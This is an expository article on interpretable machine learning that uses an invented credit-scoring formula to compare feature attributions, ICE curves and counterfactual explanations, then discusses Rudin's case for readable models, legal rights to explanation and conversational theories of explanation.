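# Interpretable machine learning models and explanations that people can question

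## What a readable model tells the person who asks about it

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand the predictions of machine learning models. A model here is a function that an algorithm fits to past cases and that a bank, a hospital or an employer then applies to new ones. It takes in facts about a case, known as features, and returns a score or a category. Some of these functions are short enough to read. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list the kinds that the field recognises as readable: decision trees, if-then rules and linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. The generalized additive model is a looser relative of the linear one. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write it as

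F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each feature adds an amount given by its own curve, and a person can plot the curves one at a time. All of these models are interpretable, meaning that a person can read and follow their structure.

Nobody can read a deep neural network in this way, because it has millions of parameters that depend on one another. Once such a model is trained, researchers compute a summary of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. A local explanation covers one prediction and a global one covers the whole model. The explainer is the person or software that gives an explanation, and the explainee is the person who receives it.

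The word "explanation" has three senses in this field. It can refer to a property of a model. When Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, the model is one a person could follow, even if nobody has explained it to them. The word can also refer to an object on a screen, such as a bar chart or a computed sentence. Guidotti and colleagues use this sense when they call an explanation an "interface" between people and a decision maker, though they add that people find an explanation they can query more usable than a fixed text. Finally, an explanation can be something one party gives another by answering their question. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish this from the property. They define interpretability as how far a person can comprehend a model,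 and explanation as an exchange of information about it with somebody. A bank could publish its whole scoring formula and attach a chart to every refusal without ever answering an applicant's letter.

### A refused application

A small example shows how much these things can differ. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) showed people three displays about a credit applicant called Alex. It used a neural network, but the score below is invented and much simpler so that readers can check every display against the formula.

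Score = 40 + a + b + c, and the bank approves anyone with 37 or more.

- a = 0.5(p − 90), where p is the percentage of payments made on time.
- b depends on the number of open loans: −4 for none, +6 for one, +3 for two, −4 for three, −8 for four.
- c = −0.2(u − 40), where u is card utilisation, the percentage of the card limit in use.

Alex makes 84% of payments on time, has three loans and uses 70% of the card limit. The terms for these are −3, −4 and −6, so the score is 40 − 3 − 4 − 6 = 27, and the bank refuses.

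Suppose the bank sends Alex a display instead of the formula, as it would have to if the model were a neural network. Three types of display are common, and each is derived from the formula in a different way.

### The feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a share of one prediction. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The shares φᵢ, added to a base value φ₀, must reproduce the prediction exactly:

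f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

The base value is the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. To find the share of one feature, imagine revealing Alex's features one after another and watching the expected score move. The share is the movement that the feature causes, averaged over every order of revealing:

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

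Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S have Alex's values.

The result then depends on how one averages over the features still hidden. The marginal version, also called interventional SHAP, draws their values from all the training data, while the observational version draws them only from applicants who match Alex on the features already revealed.

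In the marginal version, each of the formula's three terms equals its SHAP value if the terms are centred, meaning that each averages zero over the training data. They are centred if the average payment rate is 90%, the average utilisation is 40%, and the applicants with no loans, one, two, three and four make up 20%, 30%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the total. The expected score starts at 40, and revealing Alex's three loans first lowers it to 36. If payments are revealed first, the loans lower it from 37 to 33; after utilisation, from 34 to 30; and after both, from 31 to 27. The drop is four points every time, so the average is also four points and the SHAP value for loans is −4. The same reasoning gives −3 for payments and −6 for utilisation.

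Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that marginal SHAP recovers the terms of any additive model, even when the features depend strongly on one another, while observational SHAP requires the features to be independent. If people with many loans also tend to have high credit card balances, observational SHAP would attribute part of the balances' effect to the loans.

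Alex gets a bar chart with utilisation at −6, loans at −4 and payments at −3. It ranks the features correctly and shows that each one lowered the score. But they lowered it relative to the average applicant, which is easy to forget, so the same payment record can count for or against Alex depending on the training data. If the average payment rate in that data were 80%, and Alex's details and the formula stayed the same, the base value would drop to 35, Alex's payment record would contribute +2, and the sum would still be 27.

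The chart also doesn't show whether to raise or lower a feature. Bea has the same payment rate and utilisation as Alex but no loans. The loan term in her score is also −4, so she too scores 27 and her chart is identical to Alex's. Yet Bea should take out a loan, which would raise her score to 37, while Alex should close two. Xuan and colleagues point out that a negative contribution does not establish how the prediction will change when the feature changes, though some of their participants read it as if it did.

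According to Bordt and von Luxburg, a Shapley value depends on the case's feature values and not on the model's behaviour near the case, so it is not a slope. Yet Mittelstadt and colleagues cite SHAP among the methods whose weights can sometimes be read as the output's sensitivity to a feature. Alex's −4 cannot be read this way, because closing one loan raises the score by seven points and closing two raises it by ten. The Shapley value and the slope differ even where a term is a straight line. For example, utilisation has a Shapley value of −6, but each percentage point changes the score by 0.2.

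SHAP values are even harder to interpret when a model has interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. SHAP splits each joint effect evenly among the features involved. Bordt and von Luxburg show that different functions can therefore produce the same shares, and that a feature can receive a share of zero even though the model uses it in several interactions, because their effects cancel out.

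### The curve

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the direction of a feature's effect, which the bar chart does not. To draw one, as Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) describe in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, you take one case, vary one feature, hold the rest at that case's values and plot the prediction at each step. With Alex's payments and utilisation held fixed, everything except the loan term comes to 31, so the curve for loans runs as follows.

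| Open loans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex's score | 27 | 37 | 34 | 27 | 23 |

Bea and Alex have the same curve. Bea's value is at the left end and Alex's is at three, and both can see that the curve peaks at one.

In an additive model, every applicant's curve has this shape, and only the height differs. Someone with perfect payments and 10% utilisation would get 47, 57, 54, 47 and 43, and the bank would approve that person with any number of loans. Interactions between features change the shape from case to case. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature raised or lowered the outcome depending on the value of another. The average curve was almost flat, which made the feature look unimportant, but the individual curves sloped clearly up or down.

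Alex can't read the size of the loans' contribution from the curve alone. The contribution is the curve's height at three loans, 27, minus its average height over the training applicants, 31. The plot doesn't show that average, which depends on how many applicants have each number of loans. A steep curve also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is important. Alex's curve for payments would climb 50 points between 0% and 100%, compared with 20 for utilisation and 14 for loans, but payments contributed least to the refusal.

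Combining curves also requires care. Xuan and colleagues include "what could Alex change?" among the questions that ICE curves can answer, and their participants answered it by adding up the effects of several changes. This sum is exact for the score used here, but it may not be for a neural network like theirs, because each curve holds the other features fixed, and changing one feature may alter another's curve.

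### The counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate it with a person whom a lender turned down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. They designed the form for people who want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and who need not follow the model's internal logic to do so. A computer finds the change by solving

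min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual case, x′ the altered one and y′ the score one wants. The first part pushes the prediction towards y′, and raising λ makes that demand stricter. The second part keeps the altered case close to the real one. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data, so a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The distance measure also favours solutions that change few features, which are easier to communicate.

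Alex can reach 37 by changing only one feature, either cutting the number of loans from three to one or lowering utilisation from 70% to 20%. A perfect payment record alone would bring Alex only to 35. Alex can also reach 37 by combining smaller changes, such as having two loans and 55% utilisation.

Which of these Alex hears about depends on how much each feature varies among other people. Suppose the typical spread is one loan, five points of payment rate and ten points of utilisation. Having one loan is then the nearest solution, at a distance of 2, and the utilisation route is at 5. If utilisation typically varies by 20 points, the mixed route is nearest, at 1.75. The distance doesn't reflect how hard a change would be for Alex, who may find it easier to pay down a card than to settle two loans. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend giving several different counterfactuals,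 chosen with regard to what the person can change.

The definition also assumes that all other features stay constant, but in practice they may change. If Alex pays off the two loans with the credit card and utilisation rises to 80%, the score is 35 and the bank refuses again.

The counterfactual "one loan instead of three" leaves utilisation unchanged, even though utilisation contributed most to Alex's low score. Alex could easily conclude that the loans were the problem and the card was fine. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then asked what changes would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. The counterfactuals changed race to white for Black students but left it unchanged for white students. A white student who saw only their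 own counterfactual could not have told that the network used race at all. When a counterfactual changes a feature, the decision depended on that feature, but it may also have depended on features the counterfactual left unchanged.

### The questions Alex would ask

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started from the questions users ask rather than from a display. They drafted a list of questions that existing explanation methods could address, showed it to 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, and added questions the practitioners had encountered in their work. The question bank has nine categories. Some concern the system's training data, output, performance or overall logic. The categories most relevant to a refused applicant are "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that", meaning what it would take to get a different result.

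| Alex's question | Category | Answer from the formula | Display that gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did I score 27? | Why | Utilisation −6, loans −4, payments −3, from an average of 40 | Feature attribution |
| Why did the bank not approve me? | Why not | The score is 10 short; one loan instead of three would have closed the gap | Counterfactual |
| What if I close one loan? | What if | 34, still a refusal | ICE curve for loans |
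| What would get me approved? | How to be that | One loan, or 20% utilisation, or two loans with 55% | Counterfactuals |

The first two rows differ, although they look alike. The attribution explains the 13 points between Alex and the average applicant, but Alex wants to know about the 10 points between refusal and approval. Practitioners told Liao and colleagues that their tools answered "why" but not "why not". One described a clothing retailer's system that used LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. When the system reported that an item would not sell because it was boot cut, she wondered whether a skinny cut would have done better. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) reports that 16 of the 43 questions in the bank concern what a system cannot achieve and why, many of them counterfactual in form, but only three of 218 surveyed papers focused on counterfactual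 explanations.

With the formula, Alex could fill in the whole table without any display. Mittelstadt and colleagues call simplified models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations, since anyone who has one can work out what-if answers and contrasts unaided. The phrase fits a readable model even better, because there is no approximation that could be wrong. Mittelstadt and colleagues also think that giving such a kit to someone who wanted an explanation makes things harder than necessary; Alex, for example, has to know which calculation to do.

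Other questions can't be answered from the formula. Bea might ask why having no loans costs points, but the formula contains only the −4, not the reason for it. Perhaps earlier applicants without loans defaulted more often, or perhaps an analyst set the value by hand. Mumuni and Mumuni also warn that when features are correlated, the weights of a linear model no longer reliably show what each feature contributes. The loan term can therefore stand in for something else that goes with having no loans. The formula would look the same in every case. Liao and colleagues' original list of questions did not cover questions of this type, but they came up in the interviews as follow-ups about why the system uses a certain feature at all.

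Alex might also ask whether the data are right. If two of the three loans were settled long ago and the bank's records are out of date, the correct score is 37 and Alex qualifies. The formula shows how much such an error would change the score, but someone would have to check the records to find out whether there is one. Existing methods do not help much with this. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) matches each category of question to techniques, and for questions about data it recommends written documentation of the training set's source, size and possible biases. Such a document describes the people whose records trained the model, not whether Alex's own file is correct.

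Alex might also ask who chose 37 as the threshold, since it is a lending policy applied to the score and Alex would pass at 27. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people in Alex's position do ask such questions. It reports interviews with 24 people, recruited through a job agency and a housing complex for mostly retired residents, about either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for older people. Participants could ask whatever they liked before deciding whether the system should be put into use. Those who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind the deployment, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system operates.

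Schmude and colleagues sort the questions using a distinction from cognitive science, which they illustrate with an alarm clock. The clock buzzes because a circuit closed, because it is designed to wake its owner at a set time, and because the owner wants enough time before work. Alex's formula is a complete explanation of the first type. The reason for 37 is of the third type and lies with whoever at the bank weighed the cost of defaults against the business lost by refusing people.

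## The case for models that need no separate explanation

If a bank can score Alex with a formula that anyone can read, it has little reason to use a neural network and then compute displays to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues more generally that organisations should build interpretable models for decisions that deeply affect someone's life, and stop trying to explain black boxes. Rudin defines a black box as a function that is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret.

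### Why a separate explanation can mislead

A post-hoc explanation can be a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If the imitation matched the original on every possible input, the bank could use it instead, and would then have an interpretable model. So as long as the bank still needs the original, the two must differ on some inputs. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and the person receiving the explanation can't tell whether theirs is that case.

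Strictly, this applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual is a much smaller claim. "With one loan instead of three, you would have scored 37" is exactly true of Alex's model, and a computer can confirm such a claim by running the model again, however complicated the model is. Rudin objects that partial explanations leave too much out. A saliency map, for example, highlights the regions of a picture that mattered to a network's output but doesn't show what the network did with them. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph, one giving the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. For loans, a counterfactual leaves out how hard each change would be for the applicant. Rudin adds that the lender rarely knows this and that the applicant may discover it only by trying, for instance when a pay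 rise turns out to be harder to get than expected.

An imitation can also reproduce a model's predictions but give false reasons for them. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race carried weight alongside age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model can give weight to race to make up for a nonlinear effect of age that it cannot fit. Telling a defendant "the model predicts your arrest because you are black" would then describe a trend in the predictions rather than how COMPAS computed the score. Rudin would call such results "summaries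 of predictions" rather than explanations. This point is narrow, since a score that never uses race can still treat racial groups very differently.

Secrecy and complexity also cause problems when people use a score. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it's missing. A published formula would let them see the omission. COMPAS also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

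### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is short enough to print in full:

- If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where their rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

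(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, each rule in the list must cut the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are computationally hard in general, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

A 22-year-old defendant with two prior offences can see which rule applied, check the number of offences against the record, and work out that the same record at 24 would have led to the opposite prediction. Because defendants and others can read the rules, they can also object to them. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man between 18 and 20, even one with no record, which many people would find unfair.

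The comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules show that courts gained no accuracy by using a secret model, but not what a complicated machine learning model could have achieved.

Reading a model can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in its accuracy figures. The standard example comes from *Intelligible Models for Healthcare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues about predicting which pneumonia patients will die. Lipton (2016) recounts in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the model assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would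 have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contain the same pattern. In an additive model, asthma has its own term, so a doctor can see that it lowers the predicted risk and recognize this as a mistake. The doctor still has to supply the reason, because the model contains no information about how hospitals treat asthma patients.

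### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that a readable model can predict as well as a black box, at least for tables of meaningful features such as payment records. She calls the opposite belief, which leads many people to accept black boxes, a myth. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which it told entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model instead. According to Rudin, it performed as well as the black boxes, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize.

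Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. With a finite set of data, many different models usually predict almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a conjecture about typical data and does not prove that a simple and accurate model exists for any particular problem. Even where one exists, it may be hard to find.

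Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) made the broadest direct comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, tuning all of them extensively, for 68,500 model runs in total. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. A model therefore does not have to be a black box to be accurate on such data, though black boxes may still be somewhat better on average.

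Other benchmarks suggest that interpretable models are less accurate than more complex ones. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A gap of 400 points means ten wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). The Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern additive model, scored 1236 after tuning, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 1475, so CatBoost should win on about four datasets in five. Elo ignores the size of each win, but *TabArena* also compares errors. The best method on each dataset had an error that was, on average, 15.0% lower than the Explainable Boosting Machine's and 7.8% lower than CatBoost's.

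Black boxes have also improved since these comparisons. Kruschel and colleagues posted their results as a preprint in September 2024. Tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained neural networks that take a whole table of past cases as input, lead the standings reported in *TabAbax* (2026). The top one, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its pairwise comparisons. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make such networks partly readable. They replaced the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and matched existing models on 55 datasets. With such a model, a bank could tell Alex which earlier applicants counted most, but not why the network treated them as similar to Alex, because the layers that determine this remain unreadable.

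Whether a difference in accuracy matters depends on the decision. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so the black box orders 17 more pairs in every thousand correctly. The paper also found that predicting outcomes from the black box's explanations alone loses little accuracy, and it leans towards keeping the black box and explaining it. But it also illustrates, in a small way, Rudin's warning that anyone who explains a black box has two models to debug. The most obvious way of reading LIME's output inverted each of its local linear models. The researchers caught the mistake during development and wrote an automatic test for it.

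*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which studies the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors, describes the loss in performance from using interpretable models as modest, but even a small loss may be serious for a transplant patient. It suggests that a complex model may better capture some of the decisions that the study's interpretable models left unresolved. A hospital could use interpretable models for the cases they resolve and seek other help with the rest.

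Rudin objects that benchmarks hold the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading its models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and correcting them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, makes the same point. The argument is plausible, but leaderboards can't test it, and one project doesn't establish how often the gains from reading a model make up for the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one. Rudin's policy proposals depend less on settling this question. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task,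 so that others can judge whether the difference justifies using it.

### What counts as readable, and to whom

"Readable" can mean several things. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Alex's score and the three rules both pass this test. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. Each curve in an additive model may make sense in this way. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

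No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton argues that a long rule list or a linear model with a great many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A model's parts can also be misleading. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

This distinction affects how to read the evidence on accuracy. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and sorted them by Lipton's terms, classing the Explainable Boosting Machine as decomposable and decision trees as simulatable. Kruschel and colleagues' case for accuracy therefore rests on models that people read one part at a time, while Rudin's most persuasive example is one that people can understand as a whole. Billa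 and colleagues also found that the Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, tended to perform best on tasks with a numerical outcome. They found no stable ranking on yes-or-no tasks such as loan approval, so a bank would have to try several readable models to learn which suits its data.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) ask how researchers should test whether a model or an explanation is interpretable. They distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts, such as doctors making diagnoses, use the explanation in their actual work. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. They might predict the model's output from an input and an explanation (a simulation task), or say what would have to change to get a different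 output. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this last level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

| Notion | What it looks at | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | The whole calculation | Someone works through it |
| Decomposability | Each part of the model | Only as whoever finds the part intuitive |
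| Algorithmic transparency | The training procedure | Nowhere |
| Application-grounded evaluation | Success at a real task | Experts do the task |
| Human-grounded evaluation | Success at a simplified task | Participants, often lay people, do the task |
| Functionally grounded evaluation | A measurable stand-in | Nowhere |

Four of the six definitions involve a person at least implicitly, but as someone who calculates, finds things intuitive or performs a task that a researcher has set. None of them depends on what the person wanted to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim come close to this in a list of hypotheses for later research, where they suppose that explanations should differ with the user's expertise and the time available. For example, a clinician might prefer a larger model that confirms what they know, while a hospital ethicist might have narrower concerns. Lipton considers the person who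 wants to contest a decision. An explanation is useful to that person only if it makes claims that could turn out to be false. There must also be a way to challenge those claims and have the decision changed if they are false. Lipton found little published work on this.

### The state of the field in practice

Almost a decade later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, found in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that researchers still paid little attention to users. The team used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and its answers matched their own in 22 of 25 spot checks. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% tested faithfulness, 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study.

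Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should give its foundations priority over new methods, though they don't call for work on methods to stop. They say researchers should define what an explanation is for, state which properties it must have, test it on the task it is meant to support, and specify what the recipient can do with it. A model's developer may be able to retrain it, while a doctor who uses it may only be able to flag an error or ask for a constraint, and most methods don't specify who may change what. They also consider the objection that deep learning flourished without a theory, and reply that its predictions gave it a clear measure of progress, which explainability lacks.

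Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and those who named a technique named 16 different ones. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 15 had trouble explaining the results to end users, and 13 had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow. Still, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly, which fits poorly with the paper's opening statement that explanations rarely influence real-world workflows. They point out that people with good experiences may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

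The paper favors interpretable models where they are feasible but acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. Post-hoc methods are often the only option for large language models.

### From a readable model to an answer

Even where a readable model exists, somebody has to turn it into an answer. Alex's formula has three terms, but *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tests additive models on a pneumonia dataset with 46 features, where a model can have up to 46 curves. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, and 46 features make 1,035 pairs. A person could read any one of these terms, but Rudin cites psychological research that people can handle only about seven items at once. A patient who asks why the model rates them as high-risk needs someone to pick out the few terms that matter and put them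 into words. If the patient then asks why a term has the value it has, the model contains no justification, as with the points Bea loses for having no loans. The Rashomon set makes this worse, because an equally accurate model might have given that term a different value or left it out.

Rudin has a partial answer to the problem of length. A large model can still yield short explanations if it has the right structure. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who meets at least one of several conditions:

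- a credit history that is too short and at least one bad past trade
- at least four bad past trades
- at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades

The full list could contain hundreds of conditions, but the bank needs to show a refused applicant only one that applies, because that one is a complete and accurate reason for the refusal. It may not tell the applicant how to get approved, since someone who meets two conditions and fixes only the one the bank mentioned will be refused again. To explain how to get approved, the bank has to find every condition that applies to the applicant and a feasible way out of each. What the bank should show therefore depends on what the applicant is asking, which isn't in the model.

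European law also distinguishes a formula from an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions about them. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract on the basis of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company does not fulfil its duty to provide this information by handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court added that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result,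 which is roughly what a counterfactual does. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people who are significantly and adversely affected by a decision a right to clear and meaningful explanations of its main elements and of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in it.

Rudin had worried that the law left it unclear whether an explanation must be faithful to the model. The Court's insistence on the procedure actually applied partly supports Rudin's position. It is also the best reply to the objection that a readable model isn't yet an answer, because whoever selects and words the answer needs accurate information to draw on. If a bank employee or a chatbot answers Alex's questions from an inaccurate summary of the model, making the answer clearer only makes the mistake more convincing.

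Some questions about a model can be answered correctly even if the model isn't readable. Anyone who can run a neural network can find out exactly what it would output if Alex closed a loan. Readability matters more for explaining why a model gave an output, because the alternative is a summary with the weaknesses that Rudin describes. It also matters more for checking answers. With a readable scoring model, if the bank tells Alex that closing one loan would bring the score to 34, Alex can confirm it by adding four numbers. With a neural network, Alex has to trust the bank unless it lets applicants run the model themselves.

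## The case that explaining is a conversation with a particular person

An answer that Alex can check by adding four numbers may still not address Alex's question. In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton argued that such an answer fails as an explanation, even if it correctly names a cause. A person can work out a cause alone, but explaining it always requires someone to explain it to. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, divides Hilton's account into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses why an event happened and then closes a gap in the listener's knowledge. The second stage is a conversation, so Hilton holds that the rules of conversation apply to it.

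### Questions and maxims

Hilton (1991) argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". Someone who asks why the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Japan may mean "rather than win by conventional means". The usual answer is that hundreds of thousands of people would have died in taking one Pacific island after another. If the person means "on Japan in 1945 rather than on North Korea in 1951", the answer is that in 1945 the United States didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation. The war with Japan was also necessary for the bombing, but it doesn't answer the first question, because the two countries would have been at war either way. Hilton concludes that researchers should study a question and its answer together.

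The same facts can also support different conclusions depending on the type of question. Suppose Paul helps Linda today. He has hardly ever helped her before, though he helps almost everyone else he knows, and almost everyone who knows Linda helps her. In experiments with this pattern of facts, people asked why Paul helped Linda mostly pointed to something about the occasion. Hilton expects that the same people, if asked what Paul is like, would still call him helpful. Similarly, "why did the model refuse me?" and "what is this model like?" need different answers even if both draw on the same data.

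The philosopher H. P. Grice held that people in a conversation cooperate towards some purpose and expect each other to follow four maxims. Hilton applies these maxims to explanations, and a feature-attribution chart can violate all four.

- Quality: say only what you believe and have enough evidence for. Suppose the bank uses a neural network and draws Alex's chart with LIME. If nobody checks how well LIME's linear model fits, the bank is presenting figures without evidence that they are right.
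- Quantity: say as much as the purpose requires and no more. A full chart of a COMPAS score would have more than 130 bars, far more than a defendant could use.
- Relation: be relevant. Alex asks why the bank didn't approve the loan, but the chart only compares Alex with the average applicant.
- Manner: be clear and avoid ambiguity. Alex and Bea get identical bars for loans but need opposite advice.

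Breaking a maxim can mislead people because they assume that speakers follow the maxims, and they draw conclusions from what a speaker mentions. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who were also given irrelevant facts about David predicted higher grades for the 3-hour David and lower grades for the 31-hour David than participants who knew only the hours. Tetlock and Boettger suggest that people assumed the extra facts were relevant and made less extreme predictions because those facts didn't suggest either high or low grades. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared among participants who were told that the facts were a random selection. The superfluous bars of a long chart might similarly weaken the influence of the important ones, at least for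 a reader who thinks somebody chose which bars to show.

### Contrastive, selected and social

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and argued that explainable AI research had mostly ignored this work and relied on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Three of the survey's main conclusions are that explanations are contrastive, selected and social.

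"Contrastive" refers to Hilton's point that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller uses "foil" for the alternative the person has in mind, and illustrates it with an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. In the program's simple scheme, a fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. If someone asks why a picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, the answer is that the animal has five eyes, because a beetle has two and otherwise matches the fly. If the foil is a bee, the number of eyes doesn't answer the question, since a bee also has five. The answer is then that the animal has two wings instead of four and no stinger.

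People often leave the foil unstated, and Miller suggests that a system could then assume a normal case. To explain a diagnosis of glaucoma, for instance, it could compare the patient with typical people who don't have the disease. SHAP's chart does have a foil, the average applicant, but the choice of foil affects which feature looks most important. Suppose the bank instead compares Alex with a typical successful applicant, who makes 90% of payments on time, has one loan and uses 40% of the card limit. That applicant scores 46, which is 19 points more than Alex. Loans account for 10 of those points, utilisation for 6 and payments for 3, whereas utilisation came first in the comparison with the average applicant.

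"Selected" means that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. An explainer picks one or two causes, often the abnormal ones, and leaves out what the listener already knows. Miller cites an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to another person, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tended to mention whatever they thought the other person didn't know. This doesn't seem to be a special skill of socially attentive people, since *Attribution in conversational context* found that people who closely monitor how they come across were no more likely to adapt their explanations to the listener, and possibly less.

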